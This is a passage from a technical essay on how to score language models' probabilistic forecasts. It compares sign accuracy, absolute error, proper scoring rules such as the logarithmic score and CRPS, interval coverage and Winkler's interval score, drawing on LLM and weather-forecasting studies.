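Ning and colleagues found that the explanations had effects that were barely visible in sign accuracy. They turned the agent's notes into a form with six fields, including the expected direction, the expected size and what result would prove the explanation wrong. In the OpenML experiments, adding these forms widened the 80% intervals by 21% on average, but coverage was 49.3% with the forms and 51.4% without. Sign accuracy was 61.8% with the forms and 63.2% without.

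However, 78 of the 144 forms were empty because the step that filled them in from the agent's notes had produced nothing usable, so the result is weak evidence about detailed explanations. When Ning and colleagues later gave the full notes to DeepSeek V4 Flash, another model in the same family, coverage was 58.3% with the notes and 50.0% without them, while the average error barely changed.

The experiments in which the agent chose the change had a similar pattern to the forms. For changes in accuracy, the explanations increased the average interval width from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%. The average width can double because a few intervals become much wider, which adds little coverage if most of the others don't change.

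In the remaining 72 experiments, on predicting how molecules behave in toxicity tests, the explanations made repeated forecasts more consistent but barely more accurate. The average gap between two forecasts of the same change fell by 64.5%, while the average error fell only from 0.0206 to 0.0204. Explanations taken from another experiment reduced the gap almost as much, by 59.1%.

The forecasters could use an explanation if it was highly informative. In 40 artificial tasks, a note describing the hidden relationship in the data cut Flash's average error from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points. The agent's own explanations produced no confirmed gain of this kind.

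### Confidence in the sign

Suppose a model's best guess for a correlation is 0.3. If it states a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the implied probability that the correlation is positive is

$$P(r>0)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With a spread of 0.1, zero is three standard deviations below the guess and the model is 99.9% certain of a positive sign. With a spread of 0.4, it is 77% certain (76% after cutting the curve off at −1 and 1). Sign accuracy gives both answers full marks if the correlation turns out positive and no marks if it turns out negative.

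Sign accuracy counts every guess, however uncertain, whereas Gelman and Carlin's error rate counts wrong signs only among statistically significant results, where a researcher would normally claim to know the direction.

One way to score the implied probability is to square the difference between it and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive correlation and 0 for a negative one. This is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better.

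| Stated distribution | Probability of a positive sign | Score if positive | Score if negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 with a spread of 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.000 | 0.997 |
| 0.3 with a spread of 0.4 | 77% | 0.051 | 0.598 |

The narrow distribution scores better on average only if guesses like this have the right sign more than 89% of the time. If they are right 78.8% of the time, it averages 0.21, which is worse than the wide one's 0.17. Always giving a 50% chance would score 0.25.

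With enough questions, a researcher can also test whether these probabilities are calibrated. This would be a demanding test of GPT-4o's stated bell curves, because with its usual standard deviation of 0.1, any guess of 0.2 or more implied at least 98% certainty about the sign.

Lee and colleagues scored GPT-4o's confidence using the token probabilities of their four possible answers. They report large gaps between confidence and accuracy for findings of no effect, up to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they calculated these gaps separately for each true answer, which would make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives "positive" an 80% chance for 100 findings and 80 of them are positive. The model is perfectly calibrated, but for the other 20 findings its confidence is 80% and its accuracy is zero. Better evidence of overconfidence comes from a test in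 which they removed the description of the study's setting and offered "Unknown" as an option. GPT-4o chose it for only 6.8% of economics questions and 9.4% of finance questions.

Scoring the implied probability loses part of sign accuracy's appeal, because it needs a distribution and not just a best guess. It still ignores size. A guess of 0.9 with a spread of 0.3 implies the same 99.9% certainty about the sign as a guess of 0.3 with a spread of 0.1.

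### Adding absolute error

*The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024) tested GPT's forecasts of companies' earnings per share. It treats the size of the forecast as the main test and direction as a less precise one, because a test of direction counts small and large changes alike. GPT did badly on direction too. Its numerical forecasts implied the right direction 49.3% of the time, and when asked directly for the direction it was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 71.1% for human analysts.

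Absolute error, which averaged 0.26 in the correlation study, also takes size into account. GPT-4o tended to guess too close to zero for strong correlations, both positive and negative. Sign accuracy could not detect this because nearly all of those guesses had the right sign.

Absolute error is more forgiving than direction of near misses around zero. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models forecast the results of registered studies released after the models' training data ended. The best model's median absolute error was 0.054 standard deviations and its mean was 0.093, so a minority of its forecasts were much further off. If a model predicts an effect of −0.02 standard deviations and the study finds 0.03, the sign is wrong, but the error of 0.05 is smaller than that median. The forecasts were substantially better than predicting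 no effect every time, or the average effect from other papers.

Those comparisons are necessary because absolute error also has a base-rate problem. When most effects are small, always guessing zero gives a low error. In the OpenML experiments, DeepSeek's average error was 0.0837, while always guessing zero would have given 0.0834. A few large errors can also dominate the average. Six of the 144 experiments, all on one dataset of Brazilian house prices, produced 37% of DeepSeek's total error. Without those six, DeepSeek's average error was 0.0550, compared with 0.0591 for always guessing zero.

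Another way to make an average error meaningful is to work out how much data a statistical model would need to match it. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, compared language models with conventional statistical models trained on increasing amounts of US household survey data. The statistical models needed about 20 observations to match the language model's predictions of hourly wages, and about 600 to match its predictions of home ownership.

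Absolute error still doesn't account for the stated spread. If the true correlation is 0.5, a best guess of 0.3 is off by 0.2 whether its standard deviation is 0.1 or 0.4. But in the first case the true value is two standard deviations from the guess, just outside the 95% interval, and in the second it is only half a standard deviation away.

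## The case for a single score

Information content depends on the stated spread as well as the best guess, unlike sign accuracy and absolute error. A forecaster also gets the best expected score on information content by stating exactly what it believes, which is not true of coverage. A researcher who thinks this is enough could rank models by information content alone and drop direction and coverage.

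### Proper scoring rules

In a September 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, the statistician I. J. Good suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and mentioned a connection with information theory. The lecture appeared in print in 1952 and again as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992). In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the logarithmic score back to this lecture. The score is the logarithm of the probability or density that the forecaster gave to what happened, and information content is its negative.

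Suppose a forecaster believes that an unknown number $r$ follows the density $g$, but states the density $f$. A score $s$, for which lower is better, is proper if

$$E_g[s(g,r)]\le E_g[s(f,r)]\quad\text{for every } f$$

where $E_g$ is the average over values drawn from $g$. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $f$ and $g$ are the same. Sign accuracy passes only the weaker test. Predicting the more likely sign is the best policy, but every spread earns the same mark.

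Some sensible-looking scores fail even the weaker test. For example, the squared error plus the square of the stated standard deviation seems to penalize both inaccuracy and vagueness. But if a forecaster believes the standard deviation is $s$ and states $\sigma$, its expected score is $s^2+\sigma^2$. A smaller $\sigma$ always lowers this, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain.

Gneiting and Raftery use forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000 to show how much this matters. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model with different starting conditions. The spread between the runs was too small, averaging 2.13 millibars against a typical error of 3.30. Gneiting and Raftery turned each forecast into a bell curve centered on the average of the five runs, then looked for the multiple of the spread that gave the best average score over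 16,015 observations.

| Score | Proper? | Best factor |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Yes | 2.41 |
| Quadratic | Yes | 2.18 |
| Spherical | Yes | 1.84 |
| Continuous ranked probability | Yes | 1.62 |
| Density at the observed value | No | 0.05 |
| Probability within 1 millibar of the observed value | No | 0.02 |

All four proper scores correctly favoured a wider spread. The two improper scores favoured almost no spread, and other researchers had already used one of these two scores to assess real weather forecasts.

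Language models usually aren't told how their answers will be scored, so unless they were trained on the score, they can't adjust their answers to improve it. Propriety still matters because researchers use scores to choose between models, prompts and smoothing widths. Gong and Castro Fernandez, for example, chose their width of 0.4 by maximising the average logarithm of the density, much as Gneiting and Raftery chose their factor. Maximising the average density instead would probably have made Gong and Castro Fernandez's prior much narrower and more overconfident.

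### Why the truth has the lowest expected score

The proof that information content is strictly proper takes only a few lines. If the observed values really follow $g$, the expected score of someone who states $f$ is

$$E_g[-\ln f(r)]=\underbrace{-\int g\ln g\,dr}_{\text{entropy of the truth}}+\underbrace{\int g\ln\frac{g}{f}\,dr}_{\text{divergence of } f \text{ from } g}$$

The two $\ln g$ terms cancel, which leaves the expected value of $-\ln f$. The entropy measures how unpredictable the quantity is, and no forecaster can change it. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the price of stating $f$ instead of $g$. It can't be negative, because $\ln x\le x-1$ for every positive $x$, and so

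$$-\int g\ln\frac{g}{f}\,dr=\int g\ln\frac{f}{g}\,dr\le\int g\left(\frac{f}{g}-1\right)dr\le 1-1=0$$

The divergence is zero only if $f$ and $g$ are the same. When two models answer the same questions, the entropy cancels out of the difference between their expected scores. A researcher can therefore tell which model is closer to the truth without knowing the entropy.

The score is also equivalent to the returns from placing bets in proportion to the forecast probabilities, as Roulston and Smith (2002) show in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts using information theory*. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains the score in the same way. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds using the uniform prior, and a gambler spreads all their money over the possible correlations according to the tuned prior. Each result multiplies the gambler's money by the tuned prior's density at the observed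 value divided by the uniform prior's. The tuned prior's advantage of 0.42 nats per question means the money typically grows by a factor of about 1.5 per question, or about 67 over ten questions.

Adding the differences over a set of questions gives the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which statisticians use to compare two explanations of the same data. Good called this logarithm the weight of evidence.

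### Error and spread in one number

In the formula for a bell curve's information content, $\ln(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})+e^2/(2\sigma^2)$, the first term is the penalty for vagueness and grows with the spread $\sigma$. The second is the penalty for the error $e$ and shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. The table compares GPT-4o's usual stated spread of 0.1 with a spread of 0.4.

| Error | Spread of 0.1 | Spread of 0.4 | Uniform prior |
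|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.26 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 11.12 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The narrow curve scores much better than the other two when the guess is nearly right, but worse than the wide curve once the error passes about 0.17 and worse than the uniform prior past about 0.20. The tuned prior's average error was 0.26, so a spread of 0.1 would be too small for guesses that far off. These figures ignore the cut-off at −1 and 1, which would improve the wide curve's score by about a quarter of a nat for a guess of 0.7.

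The best single spread for a whole set of questions follows from the same formula. If $m$ is the mean squared error, the average score is $\ln(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})+m/(2\sigma^2)$. At the minimum its slope is zero:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}-\frac{m}{\sigma^3}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sigma=\sqrt{m}$$

The best constant spread is therefore the root mean squared error, which is the typical size of the model's errors. With that spread, the average score is $\ln(\sqrt{2\pi m})+\tfrac12$, so a model that halves its errors and adjusts its spread to match improves its score by 0.69 nats. A good score requires both accurate guesses and a spread that matches the size of the errors.

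The score also improves when a model states a wider spread on harder questions. Suppose its typical error is 0.1 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half. The best constant spread is 0.36, which scores 0.40 on average. Stating 0.1 for the easy questions and 0.5 for the hard ones scores −0.08 with the same guesses.

### Extreme misses

A common objection is that a few very bad answers can dominate the average. Suppose a model states a spread of 0.1 for 100 correlations, and its guess is off by 0.05 on 95 of them and by 0.9 on the other five. Its average score is 0.76 nats, which is worse than the uniform prior's, even though it did far better than the prior on 95 of the questions.

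Supporters of a single score can reply that the stated distributions really were bad. An error of 0.9 is nine standard deviations, and under the bell curve the chance of one that large is less than one in a billion billion. The model made such errors one time in 20. It could have limited the penalty by giving 95% of the probability to the bell curve and spreading the other 5% evenly from −1 to 1. Its score on the easy questions would have worsened only from −1.26 to −1.21, and its overall average would have improved from 0.76 to −0.97.

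That reply is less convincing if the user doesn't care how unlikely a large miss was under the stated distribution. It also doesn't help if the extreme cases come from faults in the data, such as a mislabelled column.

The median score is not proper. If errors follow a bell curve, the stated spread with the best median score is only 0.67 times the true one, because the median does not depend on how bad the worst half of the scores are. A model tuned this way would give 95% intervals that contain the truth about 81% of the time. Leaving out the worst few scores before averaging causes a milder version of the same problem.

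### The continuous ranked probability score

Scoring information content also requires a full density, and many models state only an interval. Suppose a model gives a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.90 and the true correlation is 0.1. A normal distribution with that interval scores about 16 nats. Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, scores about 5 with the same interval. The researcher's choice of curve would account for most of the difference between a very bad score and a poor one.

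Repeated sampling causes a related problem, because a set of separate answers has no density until someone smooths it. Rounded data can distort the score too. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting contest where the score gave forecasters an incentive to place very high densities on the exact values the answers could take.

The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, the one Renda and colleagues used for their priors. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits it to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. At every possible threshold, the score compares the stated probability of a value up to that point with what happened (1 if the true value $y$ was that low, 0 if not), and adds up the squared differences. The total equals

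$$\text{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac12 E|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the stated distribution. In words, this is the average distance from the draws to the truth, minus half the average distance between two draws.

Suppose a model gives 0.6 and 0.8 a probability of one half each, and the truth is 0.9. The average distance to the truth is 0.2. Two independent draws from the model's distribution differ by 0.2 half the time and are equal otherwise, so the average distance between them is 0.1. The score is the first average minus half the second, or 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. A model that answered 0.7 would score 0.2, because the score for a single number is its absolute error. This lets us compare a model that states a distribution with one that gives only a best guess, in the units of the quantity being predicted.

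Information content uses only the density at the observed value, while the continuous ranked probability score also takes into account how close the rest of the probability is to that value. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and two models each spread 10% of their probability evenly from −1 to 1. The first puts the other 90% in a narrow curve around 0.3 (with a standard deviation of 0.05), and the second puts it in a curve of the same width around −0.7. Their information content is almost the same, at 2.95 and 3.00, but their continuous ranked probability scores are 0.17 and 1.05.

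Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, approached the question from the design of experiments. He observed that scientists rarely have a clear idea of how useful their results will be, and argued for maximising the information they expect to gain. His argument requires that a score for a scientist's conclusions depend only on the density given to the truth, which statisticians call locality. He proved that any smooth, proper score of this kind must be a logarithm. The outline is short. A proper score $s$ must make $\int g\,s(f)\,dr$ smallest at $f=g$, with the total probability fixed at 1. At that minimum, $g\,s'(g)$ has to equal some constant $\lambda$ at every value of $r$, so

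$$s'(g)=\frac{\lambda}{g}\quad\Rightarrow\quad s(g)=\lambda\ln g+\text{constant}$$

Anyone who accepts locality therefore has no other score to choose. But *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, an online essay with the same title as Bernardo's paper, acknowledges that locality is harder to motivate than propriety, and Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have argued against it. A user who plans spending around a forecast usually cares whether the distribution put probability near the observed value. An analyst looking for surprising correlations has more reason to accept locality, because they rank surprise by the density at the observed value.

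The continuous ranked probability score is also much gentler on overconfidence. For the same bell curves as before, it gives:

| Error | Spread of 0.1 | Spread of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.096 |
| 0.26 | 0.204 | 0.159 |
| 0.50 | 0.444 | 0.315 |

Suppose a model's errors are always either 0.05 or 0.5. The narrow curve is the better choice by information content only if fewer than 11% of the errors are large, but by the continuous ranked probability score it remains better until about 33% are. Gneiting and Raftery regard the latter score's lower sensitivity to extreme cases as an advantage, and their weather forecasts show the same difference, with a best factor of 1.62 instead of 2.41. The lower sensitivity could equally be a drawback for someone worried about overconfident models.

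The advice to use one proper score doesn't specify which one. Bickel (2007) remarked in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that there was relatively little guidance on the choice.

### Units and difficulty

The information content depends on the units. If a researcher writes correlations as percentages, so that 0.7 becomes 70, every density is 100 times lower and every score rises by ln 100, or 4.61 nats. This doesn't affect comparisons, because all the models' scores rise by the same amount. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* gives the general rule that adding an amount to the score leaves the divergences and the best choices unchanged if the amount depends only on the outcome.

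It does mean that a score of zero has no special meaning, and that average scores for correlations are not comparable with average scores for body weights. The continuous ranked probability score has a different problem with units. Changing the units multiplies the score by the conversion factor, so in a mixed set of questions a few company valuations in dollars would outweigh hundreds of disease rates.

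Even when scores are in the same units, one set of questions may be harder than another. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only for exactly the same set of cases. A popular remedy is the "skill score", which divides a forecaster's improvement over a baseline by the largest improvement possible, but they point out that it is generally improper. Subtracting the baseline's score keeps a proper score proper if the baseline is fixed in advance.

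Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and varied how much reasoning the models did. Gemini 3 Pro had a median negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, of 4.4 with low reasoning effort and 130 with high effort. These scores cover different sets of questions, because the model gave no usable answer to 21.5% of the questions at low effort and answered all of them at high effort. Hobor and colleagues attribute the better score at low effort to the model having answered the easier questions.

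### Checking that the interval enters the score

Negative log-likelihood is another name for information content, but two studies that use the term may measure different things. Hobor and colleagues asked for a best guess and a 95% interval. They say their score measures how probable the truth is under the model's predicted distribution, and that it penalises both inaccurate estimates and miscalibrated uncertainty. They computed it with a binomial distribution for proportions and a Gaussian one for continuous quantities, but give no formula showing how the stated interval enters the calculation.

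For proportions, the score may not use the model's interval at all. The binomial distribution describes how many of $n$ people will answer yes if each does so with probability $p$. Its spread, as a share of the sample, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which depends only on $p$ and $n$. Suppose a model estimates 20% and the survey found 30%. With the model's estimate as $p$, the score is about 17 nats for a survey of 500 people and about 145 for a survey of 5,000. Neither score would change if the model's interval were 5% to 60% instead of 19% to 21%.

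Two details suggest that Hobor and colleagues did something like this. They used the same pair of distributions, binomial and Gaussian, to work out the sampling error of the true values. Their scores are also so high that they are hard to reconcile with the stated intervals. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 134, apparently a median. That score would put the truth about 16 standard deviations from the guess on a typical question, under a bell curve fitted to the stated interval. Yet 42.6% of the model's intervals contained the truth, so the typical distance should have been only about two or three standard deviations, a little outside the interval.

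If this reading is correct, the larger models' better scores show that their best guesses were more accurate, but don't measure their stated uncertainty. Anyone with the models' answers could check this by doubling the width of every interval and recomputing the score. If the score doesn't change, it isn't calculated from the intervals.

### Finding the cause of a bad score

Suppose one model's typical error is 0.20 and it always states a spread of 0.1, while another's typical error is 0.44 and it always states a spread of 0.4. Both average 0.62 nats. The first model guesses well but states far too little spread, and widening its curves to 0.20 would improve its score to −0.19. The second states about the right spread for its errors, so the best possible adjustment to its spread would improve its score by only about 0.01. A researcher who saw only the two scores wouldn't know that the first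 model needs a wider spread and the second needs better knowledge.

For bell curves with a constant spread, it is possible to split the score. If $k$ is the typical error divided by the stated spread,

$$\text{Average score}=\underbrace{\ln(\sqrt{2\pi m})+\tfrac12}_{\text{best score for these guesses}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(k^2-1)-\ln k}_{\text{cost of the wrong spread}}$$

The penalty is zero when $k$ is 1, 0.81 nats when the stated spread is half what it should be, and 0.32 nats when it is double. A wider stated spread is therefore safer when the model's typical error is uncertain.

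The split only partly answers the objection, because it requires a second measure, the typical error. Gneiting himself wrote in a set of slides that scoring rules cover both calibration and sharpness but are "one facet of forecast verification only".

The best score also doesn't guarantee accurate intervals when the assumed curve has the wrong shape. In the weather study, multiplying the original spread by 2.41 gave the best logarithmic score. But a factor of 2.11 was enough for the 90% intervals to contain the observed pressure 90% of the time, and 1.78 was enough for the 50% intervals to contain it half the time, so the best-scoring forecasts had intervals that were too wide at both levels. The tuned prior for correlations instead had 95% intervals that were too narrow.

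## The case for judging by interval coverage

People who are given a 95% interval usually act on the 95%. A hospital that orders enough vaccine to meet the upper end of a 95% interval for demand expects to run short about one time in 40, because half of the remaining 5% lies above the interval. If the model's intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time, and half the misses are on the high side, the hospital will run short one time in five. This can happen even if the model has a good average score in nats. On this view, a researcher should check that a model's 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time before comparing anything else.

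Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed ranking forecasters by the principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Unlike calibration, sharpness depends only on the forecasts and not on the outcomes, so a narrow interval is a merit only if the forecaster's intervals contain the truth as often as claimed.

The statistician Donald Rubin argued that researchers can check a prior against how often its stated intervals contain the truth, even though the prior is a personal belief. Gneiting and colleagues cite him in answer to the objection that frequencies can't prove such a belief wrong.

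Coverage also has practical advantages over information content. It requires only the two ends of an interval, so researchers don't have to assume a shape for the whole distribution. It has no units, so they can pool results from questions about correlations, body weights and company valuations. And one extreme miss in a thousand questions changes it by only 0.1 percentage points.

### Human intervals

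Psychologists and statisticians used coverage to study people long before anyone applied it to language models. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, a 1969 study that its publisher later put online, Alpert and Raiffa (2013) tested how well untrained people can state distributions for unknown quantities by asking them directly for quantiles. The range between a person's 25% and 75% quantiles is a 50% interval, so it should contain the true value half the time.

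Gelman quotes the result in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). Twice as many true values fell outside the ranges as inside, so coverage was about 33%. Alpert and Raiffa did not think it was enough to tell people to widen their ranges, because the results varied so much between questions and individuals.

Gelman also points out that someone who knows that people's intervals are too narrow may have widened theirs already, so a second correction would make them too wide. He suggests writing down a reasonable range without thinking hard about its coverage, then widening it by a fixed factor. For a bell curve, an interval with 33% coverage extends 0.43 standard deviations either side of the mean, and one with 50% coverage extends 0.67, so going from the first to the second takes a factor of about 1.5. When he tried this on the career passing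 yardage of the American footballer Tom Brady, his first range was 20,000 to 100,000 yards and the widened one was 13,000 to 150,000. The answer was 89,214, which was within the first range. A single case can't test the method. Jon Baron, whom Gelman consulted, replied that the research he knew suggested no mathematical fix would work consistently.

### How much chance can move coverage

Coverage is a proportion, so its sampling error follows the same formula as an opinion poll's. If a model's intervals contain the truth with probability $c$, and the $N$ questions are independent, the standard error is

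$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{N}}$$

The standard error of a 95% interval's coverage is about 0.5 percentage points with 2,096 questions and about 4 points with 34. The tuned prior's coverage of 89.2% in the correlation study is therefore about 12 standard errors below 95%. With 34 questions, a similar figure would be little evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated model's intervals would contain 31 or fewer of the answers (91%) about a quarter of the time. They would contain all 34 about 17% of the time.

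The formula underestimates the standard error if misses come in clusters. If a benchmark has ten pairs of columns from each dataset, and misses within a dataset have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large as the formula gives.

Small differences in coverage between models also need careful interpretation. In the forecasting benchmark by Qin and Andriushchenko, GPT-5.4 had a coverage of 75.3% and GPT-5.1 had 74.6%, a difference of about seven questions in 1,000. If the correct answer fell outside exactly one of the two models' intervals on 100 of those 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically change the difference by ten questions.

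### Testing several levels

A forecaster's intervals can have the right coverage at one nominal level and the wrong coverage at another. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the Oregon-Washington border, using 5,136 forecasts from 2003. The simplest method used the latest measured speed as its forecast and based the spread on its 19 most recent errors. The second fitted a standard time-series model to the site's own history, and the third also used readings from nearby weather towers.

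| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest speed | 50.9% | 89.2% | 7.51 |
| Site history | 55.6% | 90.4% | 6.55 |
| Site history and nearby towers | 51.2% | 88.4% | 5.31 |

Judged by its 90% intervals alone, the site-history method looks the best calibrated. Its 50% intervals were clearly too wide.

Checking coverage at several levels can also help identify the fault. If a bell curve's standard deviation is too small by a constant factor, coverage falls short at every level but still rises with the nominal level. Epstein and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time. If the only fault had been a standard deviation about half the right size, its 99% intervals would have contained the answer about 84% of the time. The actual figure was 64%, so the model was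 barely adjusting its intervals to the level in the prompt.

### Where outcomes fall in the distribution

A full distribution allows a check at all levels at once. The probability integral transform is the probability that the stated distribution gave to values up to the observed one:

$$p_i=F_i(r_i)$$

The bell curve for ice cream sales has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true correlation is 0.8, the transform is 0.84, because 84% of the curve lies below 0.8. If the true correlation is 0.4, the transform is 0.001. For a calibrated model, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the truth should fall in each tenth of the distribution a tenth of the time.

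Researchers usually plot the values in a histogram with 10 or 20 bars. A U shape often means that the distributions are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the tails. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means that the guesses are biased in one direction. The histogram for the site-history wind forecasts had a hump, which agrees with their 50% coverage. In a 20-bar histogram, the central 18 bars also give the coverage of the 90% interval.

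When a model gives only the ends of an interval, a researcher can still count the misses on each side. If a 95% interval leaves equal probability in each tail, the truth should fall below it 2.5% of the time and above it just as often. If all the misses are on one side, the model's guesses are probably biased, which a researcher could not tell from the coverage figure alone.

### What good coverage can hide

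Infinitely wide intervals cover everything, so coverage doesn't work as a score to maximise. Aiming for exactly 95% doesn't solve this. A forecaster could give infinite intervals for 95 questions out of 100 and extremely narrow ones for the other five, and hit the target without knowing anything. Coverage is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster can do as well by ignoring its beliefs as by reporting them.

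Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days of weather. On each day the state of the atmosphere is a random number $\mu$, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outcome is $\mu$ plus random noise of the same size. They compared four forecasters:

- The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and states the correct distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and states the long-run distribution of outcomes every day.
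- The unfocused forecaster mixes the correct distribution equally with a copy shifted up or down by 1.
- The last forecaster, an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, passes each day's task to one of three students at random. One student's forecasts are 0.5 too high, another's are 0.5 too low, and the third's are centred correctly but have a standard deviation 1.3 times too large.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Information content (nats) |
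|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |

All four forecasters also have nearly flat histograms of the probability integral transform. Coverage and the probability integral transform can show that a forecaster is miscalibrated, but a forecaster can pass both without being good. The four differ in interval width and information content, which is why Gneiting and colleagues end by urging researchers to assess sharpness routinely, especially when ranking forecasters.

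The uniform prior in the correlation study is a climatological forecaster, and the benchmark's design made it look calibrated. Gong and Castro Fernandez divided the range from −1 to 1 into ten equal parts and sampled 200 correlations from each, so a ten-bar histogram of the prior's transform values for those 2,000 pairs is exactly flat. The prior's 95% interval, from −0.95 to 0.95, covered 92.3% of the correlations rather than 95% because those in the two outermost parts bunch up towards −1 and 1. The prior would probably have done worse on the original Kaggle collection, which has many extreme correlations. If 30% of a collection's correlations were stronger than 0.95 in either direction, the interval would cover 70%.

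Average coverage can be right because errors in different groups cancel out. In Hamill's example, the 90% intervals of the two biased students contain the outcome about 86% of the time, and those of the third about 97%. Sorting the intervals by width would reveal the difference. A user who asks about only one kind of quantity needs to know the coverage for that kind, but splitting the questions into groups makes each figure less certain.

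The groups should also be based on things known before the outcome. Qin and Andriushchenko sorted questions by the size of the true answer and found that coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was above 100,000. Sorting by outcome can produce some drop like this even when forecasts are well calibrated. On simulated days when the outcome is 3, which is unusually high, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contain it only 58% of the time. The rough size of an answer is usually clear from the question, so this effect may account for little of the drop that Qin and Andriushchenko found. Sorting by the middle of the stated interval would show whether that is so.

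If a model states an interval from 0.50 to 0.90 for a correlation, true values of 0.49 and −0.90 count as the same failure under interval coverage. A user would hardly notice the first error, but in the second case the model has the direction of the relationship wrong.

### The interval score

Requiring calibration before comparing sharpness is difficult in practice because no real forecaster is exactly calibrated. The wind forecasts that used nearby towers had by far the narrowest 90% intervals, but also the lowest coverage, 88.4%. Gneiting and colleagues still ranked that method first, partly because it had the best continuous ranked probability score. Anyone making such a choice has to decide how much extra interval width to accept for slightly higher coverage.

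The interval score sets that price. Qin and Andriushchenko credit it to the statistician Robert Winkler, who published it in 1972. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$, and an observed value $r$, it is

$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-r)\,\mathbf{1}[r<l]+\frac{2}{\alpha}(r-u)\,\mathbf{1}[r>u]$$

The score is the width of the interval, plus a penalty if the interval misses the true value. The penalty is proportional to the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the interval, and for a 95% interval it is 40 times that distance. Lower scores are better. The table compares three 95% intervals for the same correlation.

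| True correlation | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.00 to 1.00 | −0.95 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.40 | 4.40 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| −0.20 | 28.40 | 9.00 | 1.90 |

When the truth is 0.49, the narrow interval misses by only 0.01, so it still beats the wide interval, which contains the truth. When the truth is 0.40, the wide interval again contains it and is much better. The two intervals do equally well when the narrow one misses by 0.015.

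The multiplier of $2/\alpha$ is what makes the score proper. If a forecaster raises the lower end of an interval slightly, the width falls by that amount for certain, but the penalty rises by $2/\alpha$ times that amount whenever the truth lies below. These balance when

$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\,P(r<l)=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(r<l)=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

The same argument applies to the upper end, so the best policy for a 95% interval is to leave 2.5% of the believed probability on each side. This interval has the best expected score even when the distribution is lopsided and another interval with 95% probability would be narrower.

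Scores at different levels are not comparable because the multiplier rises with the level, from 20 at 90% to 40 at 95% and 200 at 99%. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's average score was 27.92 at 90%, 55.58 at 95% and 237.57 at 99%. The score roughly doubled from 90% to 95%, as it would if the model gave the same intervals at both levels and nearly all of its score came from misses.

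The interval score also can't replace coverage for researchers who want 95% intervals to contain the true value 95% of the time. Suppose a model's 95% intervals are 0.2 wide and miss by an average of 0.02 on one question in ten. Its coverage is only 90%, but its interval score is 0.28, far better than that of a calibrated model with intervals 1.9 wide. These researchers therefore need to report both the interval score and coverage.

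### Quantities of very different sizes

Like the continuous ranked probability score, the interval score is in the units of the quantity, so the largest quantities would dominate the average. Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms of the interval's ends and of the true value before scoring:

$$S_{\log}=\ln\frac{u}{l}+\frac{2}{\alpha}\ln\frac{l}{r}\,\mathbf{1}[r<l]+\frac{2}{\alpha}\ln\frac{r}{u}\,\mathbf{1}[r>u]$$

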